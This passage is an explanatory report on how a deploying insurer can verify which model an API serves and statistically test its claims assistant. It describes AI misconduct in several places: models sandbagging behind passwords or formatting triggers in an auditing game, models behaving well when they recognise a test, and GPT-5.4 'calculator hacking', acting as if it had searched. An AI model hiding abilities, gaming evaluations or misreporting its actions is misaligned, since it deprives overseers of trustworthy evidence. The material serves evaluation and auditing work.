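*API-TAIL* (2026), by researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a way to check whether an API serves the advertised model. The auditor runs a copy of that model and calculates how unlikely it would be to write each of the API's answers. The auditor then adjusts one temperature setting for the whole batch to correct for most of the effect of the host's configuration. Finally, the auditor counts the answers that remain very unlikely and compares the count with a threshold based on many legitimate configurations.

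On 26 honest endpoints, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9 per cent. With 200 requests, the method detected a 10 per cent substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The researchers also recalibrated two earlier methods to allow for the same legitimate configurations. One was Gao and colleagues' test. The other, described in *DiFR* (2025), compares one API answer per prompt with about 100 from a local copy and checks whether the ranks are spread evenly. Neither detected a 10 per cent substitution with 200 requests. The comparison used short answers and the researchers' own adaptations of the earlier methods, so those methods may do better in other conditions.

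API-TAIL is poor at detecting substitution by closely related models. When the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running with default settings on its developer's platform, the test detected it only 7 per cent of the time, even when the substitute answered a quarter of the requests. The method also requires the advertised model's weights, so it can't be used for closed models. For the insurer, a 10 per cent substitution would affect 20,000 conversations a month.

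*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) and *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describe audits that also estimate the share of requests sent to another model. All these audits depend on the host treating the auditor like any other customer. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists benchmark evasion as one way to defeat them, in which a dishonest host recognises the test prompts and sends only those to the advertised model. The insurer should therefore keep its prompts private and mix them with ordinary traffic.

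### Contract clauses against benchmarking

The insurer also has to check that the terms of service allow these tests. Abraham and Bucknall found that the terms of six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking or could plausibly do so. Cohere had the highest percentage score for transparency, but its terms prohibit using the service for "benchmarking or competitive purposes". Together AI, a host, has a similar ban. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their services to compete with them.

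The researchers counted six by reading the terms strictly and treating both kinds of clause as restrictions. A clause about competing products would probably not stop an insurer from testing its own claims assistant, since the insurer is not building a rival model, but an explicit ban on benchmarking might. The risk is greater for an evaluator that also develops models. In July 2025 Anthropic ended OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause on competing products, and news reports at the time mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

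Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith benchmarking in audits, governance and academic research. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider. Until such a rule exists, the insurer should get written permission for its tests, including permission to share the results with its regulator.

### Hashes and signed claims

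Evidence stronger than a comparison of outputs has to come from the companies that hold the weights.

The simplest check is a content hash. The developer's safety report could include a hash of the tested weights, so that anyone with a copy of the weights could check it. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose attaching signed claims to that hash, including what data and code went into the model and which security scans it passed. A company's systems would check the signature and the claims before admitting the model, and quarantine it if the evidence was missing. They have not yet tested how well this works. The method would suit an insurer that ran an open-weight model itself.

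A hash is less useful for a hosted model, because the customer never receives the file. The host Replicate identifies each deployment by a content hash and keeps old versions available, which Abraham and Bucknall consider the strongest link in their sample. This protects the insurer against accidental changes and confusion between versions. But a dishonest host could report the correct hash and run a different model, so the insurer still has to trust the host.

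### Attestation by hardware

Hardware-based attestation transfers much of that trust to the company that made the processor. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, explains the procedure for a public agency, and the insurer could use the same steps:

1. The host starts the model inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the hardware whose memory the host's own operating system cannot read.
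2. The processor calculates a hash of the code and configuration loaded there, which engineers call a measurement.
3. The insurer sends a new random number as a challenge.
4. The processor signs a report containing the measurement and the number, using a key that the insurer can trace to the manufacturer.
5. The insurer checks the signature, compares the measurement with an approved value and confirms that the number is the one it sent. This last check prevents the host from reusing an old report.

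Attestation can identify a model only if the measurement covers the weights as well as the software. It does not verify any filter or router outside the protected area, so it can confirm which weights are running without establishing that the model served is the one that was tested.

A developer can also run its safety tests in such an environment. Bicakci calls this approach "attestable audits" and credits it to earlier work. The hardware would sign a record containing the hash of the weights, the test and the score. If the host's live service later attested to the same hash, the insurer could check that the score came from the same weights used to serve its customers.

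The overhead of verification depends on how much the system checks. Liu (2026) reports in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* that AFTUNE, which records a model's computations and rechecks samples of them inside protected hardware, adds 14 to 83 per cent overhead. Plain attestation does not require this recording or rechecking.

Liu also explains that a provider must commit itself before a check begins, because if a verifier asks for internal data only after an answer arrives, the provider can serve customers from a cheaper model and run the advertised one only for the verifier. In Liu's method, the provider publishes each answer with a hash of a record of the model's internal features, and the verifier then chooses which parts of the record to inspect. The method caught all 17 imitations Liu tried, on models of up to 9 billion parameters,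 and added at most 2.1 per cent to the running time when the server handled 32 requests together. A provider could still pass by running both models for every request. On Liu's equipment, this would save only about 3 per cent of the time needed for honest service, though the saving could differ on other equipment.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptographic proofs do not require the insurer to trust the host or the chip maker. The developer publishes a commitment, a short value that ties it to one set of weights. When the model answers a prompt, the host expresses each step of the calculation as equations and produces a proof that the equations all hold for the committed weights. The insurer checks the proof against the prompt, the answer and the commitment, without running the model. A zero-knowledge proof also keeps the weights secret, which the developer of a closed model would insist on.

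These proofs were impractical for large models until recently. Gao and colleagues cited a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image-recognition model. In April 2026 Bicakci still considered the computation prohibitive for language models with tens of billions of parameters. By November two systems had handled models of that size or larger.

The table gives measurements for three systems. The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The figures for Sable and for FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, come from Solberg's *Sable* (2026).

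| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Keeps weights secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B, 7 billion parameters | 388.3 seconds for one inference | 183 kB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | About 18.8 MB | Yes |

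Maverick is the largest of the three models, but it uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token, so the proof takes much less computation than its total size suggests. The systems also prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof covers a single token, the model's most likely continuation of a passage. A Sable proof covers a whole reply, including the random choices made while generating it. This comparison comes from Solberg, the developer of Sable, which competes with FlashProve.

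Proving a reply with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating it, and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. If every conversation were that long, proving the insurer's 200,000 monthly conversations would cost about $12,800 and occupy about seven graphics processors full time. Proving the answers in a safety test of 1,200 prompts would cost about $77 and take one processor about 31 hours.

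In its present form, Sable is unsuitable for closed models, because someone could reconstruct the weights from about 20,000 proofs. The insurer's traffic would reach that number in three days. Sable also proves the output of a modified model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. On a standard text sample, the modified model's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3 per cent of positions. The proof covers only the modified model, so a developer would have to run its safety tests on that model too.

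*FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes proofs for commercial APIs in which the developer commits to the weights when it publishes the model. The developer could print the same commitment in the system card so that every later proof could be compared with it. The proof system needs about 32 bytes of extra storage per parameter, or nearly 13 terabytes for a model the size of Maverick.

To prove a test score, the developer has to prove that the model produced each answer, and then either publish the answers for others to mark or prove that they were marked correctly. It should also commit to the prompts and the number of runs in advance. Otherwise, it could report results selectively and still produce a valid proof.

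Even a perfect proof shows only that a particular score came from particular weights. It does not show that the questions resembled those of real policyholders, that the testers tried hard enough to cause failures or that the grader marked the answers correctly. The proof would be equally valid if the model behaved well because it detected that it was being tested.

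## What a deployer's own tests can show

Even if the insurer knows which model answers, it has to test the finished application to estimate how often its assistant will fail. It normally has only black-box access to the model inside. A result such as "no leaks in 3,000 conversations" can support a firm conclusion, but only about a failure the insurer defined in advance and only for conversations like the ones it tested.

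### An audit as a hypothesis test

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats an audit as a hypothesis test, the standard statistical procedure for deciding between two claims on limited evidence. The auditor expresses the requirement as a number, g, that is zero or less if the system complies. For the claim about leaked files, the insurer could use:

g = true leak rate − tolerated leak rate

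It then has to settle four things before it starts testing:

- The property: an answer counts as a leak if it contains information from the file of anyone except the policyholder who has logged in.
- The input distribution: the test conversations are a random sample of a normal month's traffic.
- The tolerated rate: 0.1 per cent, or 200 conversations a month, since tests cannot establish zero.
- The error levels: the insurer accepts at most a 5 per cent chance of approving an assistant that leaks more than this, and decides how often it is willing to reject one that leaks far less.

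The insurer also has to choose which claim stands if the evidence is weak, which the paper compares to the burden of proof in law. If the insurer presumes that the assistant complies, a small test will usually not overturn that presumption. An assistant that leaks in 0.5 per cent of conversations, five times the tolerated rate, has about a 61 per cent chance of completing 100 conversations without a leak. If the insurer presumes that the assistant does not comply, it needs enough conversations without leaks to overturn the presumption, and 100 are too few. The second presumption is safer for a deployer that is responsible for the leaks.

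New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the city's rules call for enough data to reach statistical significance, but they do not specify what the auditor should presume. A statistically significant result can only reject a presumption, so an auditor who presumes that a tool is fair cannot get a significant result confirming that it is. Under that presumption, employers also have an incentive to provide as little data as possible.

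### What a clean test rules out

Suppose that the assistant leaks with probability p in each conversation, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no leak in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest leak rate that a clean test leaves plausible, at 95 per cent confidence, is the rate at which this chance equals 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. After 3,000 clean conversations, the upper limit is 0.1 per cent, or 200 leaks a month, though the true number could be zero. The confidence level means only that an assistant with a higher leak rate would pass such a test less than 5 per cent of the time.

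If leaks appear, the insurer can calculate the leak rate at which it would see that many or fewer only 5 per cent of the time.

| Leaks in 3,000 conversations | Upper limit on the leak rate | Upper limit per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 200 |
| 1 | 0.16% | about 320 |
| 2 | 0.21% | 420 |
| 5 | 0.35% | about 700 |

Halving the limit takes twice as many tests. To support a limit of one leak in a million conversations, the insurer would need about three million conversations without a leak, which is 15 months of its entire traffic.

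If the insurer requires a test with no leaks, it will also reject some good assistants. An assistant that leaks in 0.01 per cent of conversations, or 20 a month, has a 26 per cent chance of leaking at least once in 3,000 conversations. If the insurer runs 4,750 conversations and allows one leak, this assistant has a 92 per cent chance of passing, while one that leaks at the tolerated rate still has a 5 per cent chance.

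The insurer would probably want to fix a fault as serious as a leak whatever the pass mark. It then needs new conversations for the retest, because reusing data across audits invalidates the statistical guarantees, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* warns. Testing many properties also makes a chance pass more likely. If the insurer tests 20 properties at the 5 per cent level and the assistant is just over the limit on all of them, the assistant will pass one by chance on average.

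The limit also covers only the leaks that the insurer notices. If its checks catch 80 per cent of all leaks, a test of 3,000 conversations that finds none supports a limit of 0.125 per cent, or 250 leaks a month.

### Real use and adversaries

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and drawn from the conversations the assistant will have in use. Ten conversations with each of 300 customers are not 3,000 independent trials if leaks depend on the customer, for instance on whether someone else has the same name. In the worst case, each customer counts as only one trial, and the limit rises to about 1 per cent.

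A random sample also contains few examples of rare situations. If a shared name affects one conversation in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 will include about three. The insurer can learn more by creating 300 test conversations that involve shared names. If none of the 300 produces a leak, the leak rate for such conversations is below about 1 per cent. Only 200 real conversations a month involve a shared name, so they would cause at most about two leaks a month. The insurer still needs to test the rest of its traffic separately.

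*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) automates this idea. It reports that a model's failures concentrate in particular parts of the input space, so its method repeatedly shifts sampling towards inputs where failures have appeared. It then weights each result by how common that input is in normal use, a technique called importance sampling. The method also includes some ordinary samples to prevent a few results from receiving enormous weights.

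These assumptions do not hold for an adversary. A dishonest policyholder does not choose his questions at random, and if he finds one that works, he can ask it again and share it with others, even though ordinary customers might trigger the same flaw only once in a million conversations. The insurer therefore needs red-teaming as well. If 500 red-team attacks all fail, the upper limit of 0.6 per cent on the success rate would apply only to further attacks generated in the same way, and real attackers could succeed more often.

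*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) explains that automated red-teaming finds severe failures by moving towards prompts that cause them, so it does not estimate how probable those failures are. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that such a search can also find failures too rare to matter in practice, or miss real ones by looking in the wrong place.

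### Estimating rarer failures

Several groups have tried to estimate rare failures without running millions of tests, some by using the fact that a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most predictable answer to each request, 1.6 per cent of the requests produced a harmful reply. After 10,000 random answers to each request, 74.0 per cent of the requests had produced at least one harmful reply. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6 per cent but reached only 63.9 per cent, so a test with one answer per request would not have shown the difference between the two models.

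These percentages depend on the automated judge that marked the answers. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would cause about 63 per cent of the requests to be counted as having produced harm. The insurer should still ask its most sensitive test questions many times, since a policyholder can do the same.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, use these small probabilities to forecast behaviour at a larger scale. They estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, which is how often the model would show the unwanted behaviour if it answered that prompt many times. They found that the probability for the riskiest prompt rises predictably as the number of prompts grows. For example, if this probability is 10⁻⁶ for the riskiest of 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ for the riskiest of 1,000, the exponent has shrunk by a third for a tenfold increase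 in prompts. If this continues, the exponent for 100,000 prompts will be 4 × ⅔ × ⅔ ≈ 1.78, or a probability of about 1.7 per cent. In practice, the method fits a line to the ten highest values in the test.

The researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across their main misuse tests, the method underestimated the highest probability 34 per cent of the time. The insurer's step from 1,000 test prompts to 200,000 conversations a month would be within the range they studied. However, they assumed that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution and that adversaries do not adapt.

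The amount of sampling required is another obstacle for a deployer. The researchers took most of their probabilities directly from the model, but a tester who sees only text has to estimate them from repeated answers. With 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, the insurer would need 100,000 answers, and most elicitation probabilities well below 1 per cent would still be estimated as zero.

Angell and colleagues use fewer samples by altering the model's activations to create an unsafe version that fails more often. They sample from that version and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. For example, if 5 of 500 answers are harmful and the original was 100 times less likely to write each one, the estimate is 5 ÷ 500 ÷ 100, or one in 10,000. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in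 *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, repeatedly direct more of the sampling towards partly written answers that seem to be heading for a failure, so they don't need an unsafe version. Both methods need access to the model's internals, so the insurer could not use them on a hosted model.

Eshra and colleagues developed a method that works with black-box access. It generates prompts from a fixed mathematical distribution, keeps those that produce the most severe behaviour and searches for similar prompts that produce worse behaviour. The probability of the final, severe behaviour is the product of the probabilities at each stage. If each of two stages keeps the worst 10 per cent, and 30 per cent of the last sample crosses the final threshold, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3 per cent. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often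 a model would write excessively long answers. The researchers tested it on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open-weight models.

The insurer cannot use this figure as a leak rate, because the generated prompts do not represent policyholders' questions. Eshra and colleagues say that their probabilities do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in deployment. The search also needs a severity score that rises gradually, such as the length of an answer. A leak either happens or does not, so the insurer would have to invent a measure of how close the assistant came to leaking.

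### Replaying real conversations

For more common failures, the most useful method for the insurer is probably one that OpenAI researchers tested on ChatGPT traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying information and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model then wrote the next reply. An automated grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers later compared the rate of each with its rate in real use.

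Across several releases in the GPT-5 series, some kinds of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common. In the categories where both methods applied, the replay predicted the direction of these changes correctly 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for OpenAI's usual tests on deliberately difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the replay did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

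Outsiders can try the same approach with public data. The researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, through each of three models. The rates they measured differed from those in real use by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. A regulator without access to a developer's logs could use WildChat to compare chatbots roughly, although the researchers have not shown that this works for other developers' models or for agents.

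The insurer has better material for its own tests, because it can log every conversation its assistant holds. It can replay a random sample whenever it considers a new model or prompt. When it removes identifying information, it should replace customers' names consistently, so that two customers who shared a name still share one. Otherwise, it would remove a situation that might cause a leak.

Most of the large errors in OpenAI's forecasts came from differences between the replay environment and the real service. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. For the insurer, this means replaying conversations through the whole application, with a test copy of the customer database, instead of sending old questions to the model alone.

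### From the model to the application

The components the insurer adds around the model can change its behaviour. Neumann and Singh sort these components by effect. Retrieved files and tools add information or abilities, system prompts and fine-tuning change how the model processes information, and a customer's history adds personal context. Filters remove material, and formatting rules change how the answer looks.

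These effects can interact. Suppose the insurer's search software fetches the wrong file and a privacy filter then removes the name from the answer. The policyholder would read about a stranger's diagnosis, but a tester who searched the answers for other customers' names would find nothing. The model and the filter could each pass when tested separately.

Neumann and Singh argue that tests of the whole application can catch such effects but often cannot identify the cause. The insurer can narrow down the cause by running the same conversations on the bare model, then adding the system prompt, the retrieved files and the filters one at a time. Four components that can each be on or off make 16 combinations, so the insurer could test the full application first and the other combinations only after finding a failure.

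Some components also operate only under certain conditions. If the application sends 1 per cent of conversations down a separate path for medical emergencies, a random sample of 3,000 will contain about 30 of them. Even if the test finds no failures among those 30, the failure rate on that path could still be nearly 10 per cent. Neumann and Singh make a conceptual argument and do not measure how often interactions cause harm, so the insurer has to measure this in its own system.

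Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, warn that a company adapting a model can unintentionally weaken the original developer's safeguards. They cite, among other experiments, a 2023 study by Qi and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning can compromise safety even when users do not intend it. The 2025 paper does not measure how large the loss is. The effect could differ between models and training sets, so an old figure for another model would be a poor guide to the effect of training a current model on the insurer's claims letters.

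The insurer should therefore run the same safeguard tests before and after any fine-tuning, and check again for leaks afterwards. If the claims letters used for fine-tuning contain customers' details, the model might repeat them even if the database releases only the right file.

### The Epic sepsis models

Hospitals have already seen a developer's test results differ from their own. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes health-record software, released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model was a statistical formula, not a language model, but the hospitals similarly depended on a supplier's proprietary product.

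Researchers measured the sepsis model's accuracy by the area under the curve, the probability that the model gives a patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports values from 0.47 to 0.83 in independent tests.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests several reasons for the poor results. One is that the model used antibiotic prescriptions as a predictor. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the model could appear accurate without giving them an earlier warning. Epic may also have compared the model's predictions with outcome labels that did not match the clinical definition of sepsis.

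Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a locally trained model that uses a clinical definition of sepsis. Epic told Wong and colleagues in a video meeting that its own tests at three sites found areas under the curve of 0.83 to 0.86. The researchers then tested the second version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems and found areas of 0.82 to 0.92. On the same encounters, the first version scored 0.65 to 0.84.

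The developer's headline figure held up this time, but it left out much of what a hospital needs to know. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have to set its alert threshold at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare could set its threshold at 37. If Michigan used Emory's threshold, it would miss more than 40 per cent of its cases.

False alarms were also common. Of every 1,000 encounters at Michigan, about 41 involved sepsis. At the threshold of 14, the model would flag about 25 of these and wrongly flag about 160 others, so only 13 per cent of the flagged patients would have sepsis. These figures leave out some difficult cases because, on Epic's advice, the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available. This removed 9.8 to 30.1 per cent of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

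Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital validate the model on its own patients. By August 2025, 95 health organisations were using the second version, but more than 100 still used the first, even though the model had been improved and evidence had been published. The insurer faces a similar problem with thresholds if it uses a filter to block suspicious requests, because a setting that works well on the developer's test traffic could block many innocent questions about medicines.

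### When the model recognises a test

All the calculations so far depend on the assistant behaving the same way in tests as in real use. To measure how easily a model can tell the two apart, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation or real use. It classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of transcripts from traditional tests as evaluations, depending on the type of test, compared with 5.38 per cent of real conversations. Obvious cues, such as exam-style questions, seemed to explain much of the difference.

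In the worst case, the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, so the tests it recognises provide no evidence about real use. If the model recognised 98.9 per cent of the insurer's 3,000 tests, only 33 would provide evidence, and the upper limit on the leak rate would rise from 0.1 to about 9 per cent. If it took 5.38 per cent of the conversations for tests, about 2,840 would still provide evidence, and the limit would stay close to 0.1 per cent.

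The true effect is probably smaller than in the worst case, because a model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one while working. GPT-5.2's written reasoning explicitly mentioned being evaluated in 1.2 per cent of runs in one group of tests for misaligned behaviour and 26.8 per cent in another, compared with 0.018 per cent of real conversations. A model could also notice a test without writing this down or changing its behaviour. Rates for newer models may differ, but Apollo Research's experience with Astra suggests that the problem persists.

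Replayed conversations reduce the problem considerably. On the researchers' three measures of evaluation awareness, rates in replays were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. The insurer should therefore build most of its tests from its own logs, keep the usual system prompt and avoid invented customers with names like "Test User". It can also run the same task in an obviously artificial form. If the assistant behaves better in that form, the insurer has reason to distrust its other artificial tests.

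### A test plan for the insurer

The insurer should write down its definitions, sample sizes and pass marks before it sees any results. The sample sizes in the table give an assistant exactly at the limit a 5 per cent chance of being approved. For policy clauses, a sample of 630 questions also gives an assistant with 97 per cent accuracy about an 80 per cent chance of passing.

| Claim or upstream result | What to do with it | The insurer's own test |
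|---|---|---|
| Astra leaks less data than Sol in OpenAI's office tasks | Reuse it to choose between the models | None needed for the choice |
| Results on biological weapons and hacking | Reuse them as background; the insurer lacks the expertise and access to repeat them | None |
| The assistant quotes the correct clause at least 95 per cent of the time | Test it from scratch, since no upstream test covers the insurer's policies | 630 real questions marked by experienced staff; pass with no more than 22 wrong answers |
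| The assistant does not leak files | Repeat the upstream tests on the finished application | 3,000 replayed conversations and 300 with shared names, all without a leak; a separate audit of the database's access rules |
| The model resists prompt injection | Repeat the tests with the insurer's own document formats and tools | Invoices and letters with hidden instructions, with at least 15 attempts per scenario; fix every success and do not treat the result as a rate for real attackers |
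| The model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones | Repeat the tests in every language that policyholders use, and after any fine-tuning | About 1,200 prompts per version to detect a fall in refusals from 94 to 91 per cent |
| Leaks are rarer than one in a million | The insurer cannot test this before launch | None; limit what the database can release |
| The model has no hidden objective | The insurer cannot test this from outside | None; ask whether anyone has examined the model's internals |

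After these tests, the insurer could run a pilot in which staff check each answer before the policyholder sees it. This would test the assistant on real questions, and staff could stop a leak before it did any harm.

Once the assistant is fully in service, staff could review a random 3,000 conversations each month. If they found no leaks in a year, those 36,000 conversations would lower the limit to about 17 leaks a month. The insurer can combine the months only if the model and the rest of the application have stayed the same, so it has to restart the count after any change that might affect leaks.

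## What access to a model's internals adds

The insurer cannot determine from its own tests whether the model has a hidden objective, what it could do if someone tried harder to draw out its abilities, or how often it fails in ways too rare to sample. Grey-box and white-box access let a tester measure things that do not appear in the text of the model's answers. Each kind of access helps with some questions and hardly at all with others, so whether it is worth negotiating for depends on which claim the insurer wants to check.

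### Output probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A black-box tester sees only the chosen token and has to estimate the probabilities from repeated answers. Giving the tester the probabilities directly reduces this sampling noise. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an example of what deeper access offers.

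Suppose that the claims assistant answers coverage questions with a clause number. On half of the questions it has a 99 per cent chance of giving the right number, and on the other half it has a 91 per cent chance, so its accuracy is 95 per cent. If the insurer collects one answer to each of n questions, the variance of the measured accuracy is:

variance = (variation between questions + randomness within questions) ÷ n = (0.0016 + 0.0459) ÷ n

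With 630 questions, the standard error is about 0.9 points. Using the probabilities removes the second term and cuts it to about 0.16 points. The insurer would need roughly 30 times as many answers to get the same precision from text alone.

The gain disappears if the model always gives the same answer to a given question, since there is no randomness to remove. It also shrinks if the model reasons in writing before it answers, because the probability of the final number depends on that reasoning.

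Token probabilities are more useful for rare failures. The chance that a model writes a particular sentence is the product of the chances of its tokens. If the assistant has a 1 in 100 chance of starting a sentence that describes a stranger's diagnosis, and then a 1 in 1,000 chance of finishing it, the chance of the whole sentence is 1 in 100,000. A black-box tester would need about 300,000 answers to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. But the calculation covers only one wording of the leak, so it gives a minimum for the leak rate. It also requires a host that will score text supplied by the tester, not just text the model has written.

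Charnock and colleagues explain that a developer might refuse to share the probabilities because an outsider can use them to work out details of the model's size and architecture, which developers treat as trade secrets.

### Fine-tuning

A model can fail a test because it lacks an ability or because training has taught it not to show one. Fine-tuning helps testers tell which is the case. The tester takes a few examples of correct answers and adjusts the model's weights to make such answers more likely. If the model's score then rises sharply, it probably had the ability already, since so few examples could hardly have taught it.

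In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to recover dangerous knowledge from models that were supposed to have lost it. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, and applied eight published methods for "unlearning" biology that someone could misuse, which gave them 65 models, including several versions from each method. They then used five attacks that change only the prompt and six that tamper with the model's weights or activations.

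The table shows scores on a multiple-choice test of the supposedly removed biology knowledge, for the original model and the best version from three of the methods.

| Model | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
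| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

When tested with prompts alone, the model treated with representation rerouting scored little better than random guessing, so the method seemed to have worked almost perfectly, but fine-tuning restored nearly all of the lost performance. Every fine-tuning attack used at most 16 adjustments to the weights and 128 examples, and a single adjustment raised scores by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Tamper attack resistance withstood fine-tuning better, but it had damaged the model so badly that the model struggled to write fluently.

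The stronger of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute also ran a private prompt attack that the rest of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of them. A tester can therefore use fine-tuning to make a cautious estimate of what an undiscovered prompt might extract. The estimate can be far too high for a hosted model, since someone using a chat window cannot change its weights. All 65 models also came from one small model, so the figures may not carry over to larger ones.

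Fine-tuning is less reliable for finding out whether a model has been hiding an ability. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do during a test. Researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic formed two teams. The red team prepared five models:

- Cedar imitated a much weaker model on most tasks unless the prompt contained a password.
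- Oak underperformed only on hacking tasks, and only when the descriptions of its tools had the usual four-space indentation.
- Baobab, Maple and Yew were honest, although Baobab overused double negatives and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning.

The blue team had the weights of all five models but did not know which were sandbagging. It spent up to 160 person-hours studying transcripts, trying prompts and probing activations, but did not train the models. It classified one of the five correctly. It suspected all three honest models and concluded that only Cedar, which was sandbagging, was fit to deploy.

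The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune. Fine-tuning Cedar on one correct demonstration restored its full performance, and the team raised its estimate of the probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25 to 96 per cent. It also concluded that Maple was not sandbagging. But it ran out of time to train any model on the hacking tasks, and it withdrew its correct verdict on Oak, so it finished with two correct verdicts out of five.

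Later analysis showed that one demonstration of the right task restored the performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score is weak evidence of concealment. A regulator worried about a dangerous capability may not need to know whether the model was concealing it, because the higher score matters either way. Training on a different task did not work, so the tester needs at least one correct solution to the task the model is failing. Taylor and colleagues add that passwords may be easier to overcome than sandbagging that arises from a model's own goals.

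Testers can also use fine-tuning to look for hidden behaviours without knowing what triggers them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes training a small part of a model on examples of a behaviour and checking whether that behaviour emerges. The tester must already suspect the behaviour and have examples of it. The paper presents the method as a proof of concept and gives no rates for false alarms or missed cases.

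### Gradients

Gradients make the search for harmful prompts more efficient. For example, a tester may want to know whether an instruction hidden in an invoice could make the assistant reveal a file. A tester with only black-box access has to try one wording after another, but one with gradients can calculate which changes to the wording are most likely to make the attack work and try those first.

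Two of Che and colleagues' five prompt attacks used gradients, yet the best of the five raised the score after representation rerouting by only two points. A better search through prompts can find only what a prompt can elicit, and the missing 40 points appeared only when the attack altered the model itself. Gradients are therefore useful for checking claims about what an attacker could do through the insurer's application, and fine-tuning is useful for checking claims about what knowledge the model contains.

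### Activations and probes

A tester can also look for signs of a particular state, such as lying, in a model's activations. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples. To build a lie detector, the tester collects replies known to be honest or false and records the model's activations while it processes each one. The tester then trains the probe to tell the two groups apart and checks it on new replies.

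Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, used probes to compare the value of three resources an auditor might negotiate for: access to the model, the number of queries or transcripts, and computing power, which they measured by the size of the probe. They varied all three, trained a new probe for each combination, and recorded how well it did on three tasks.

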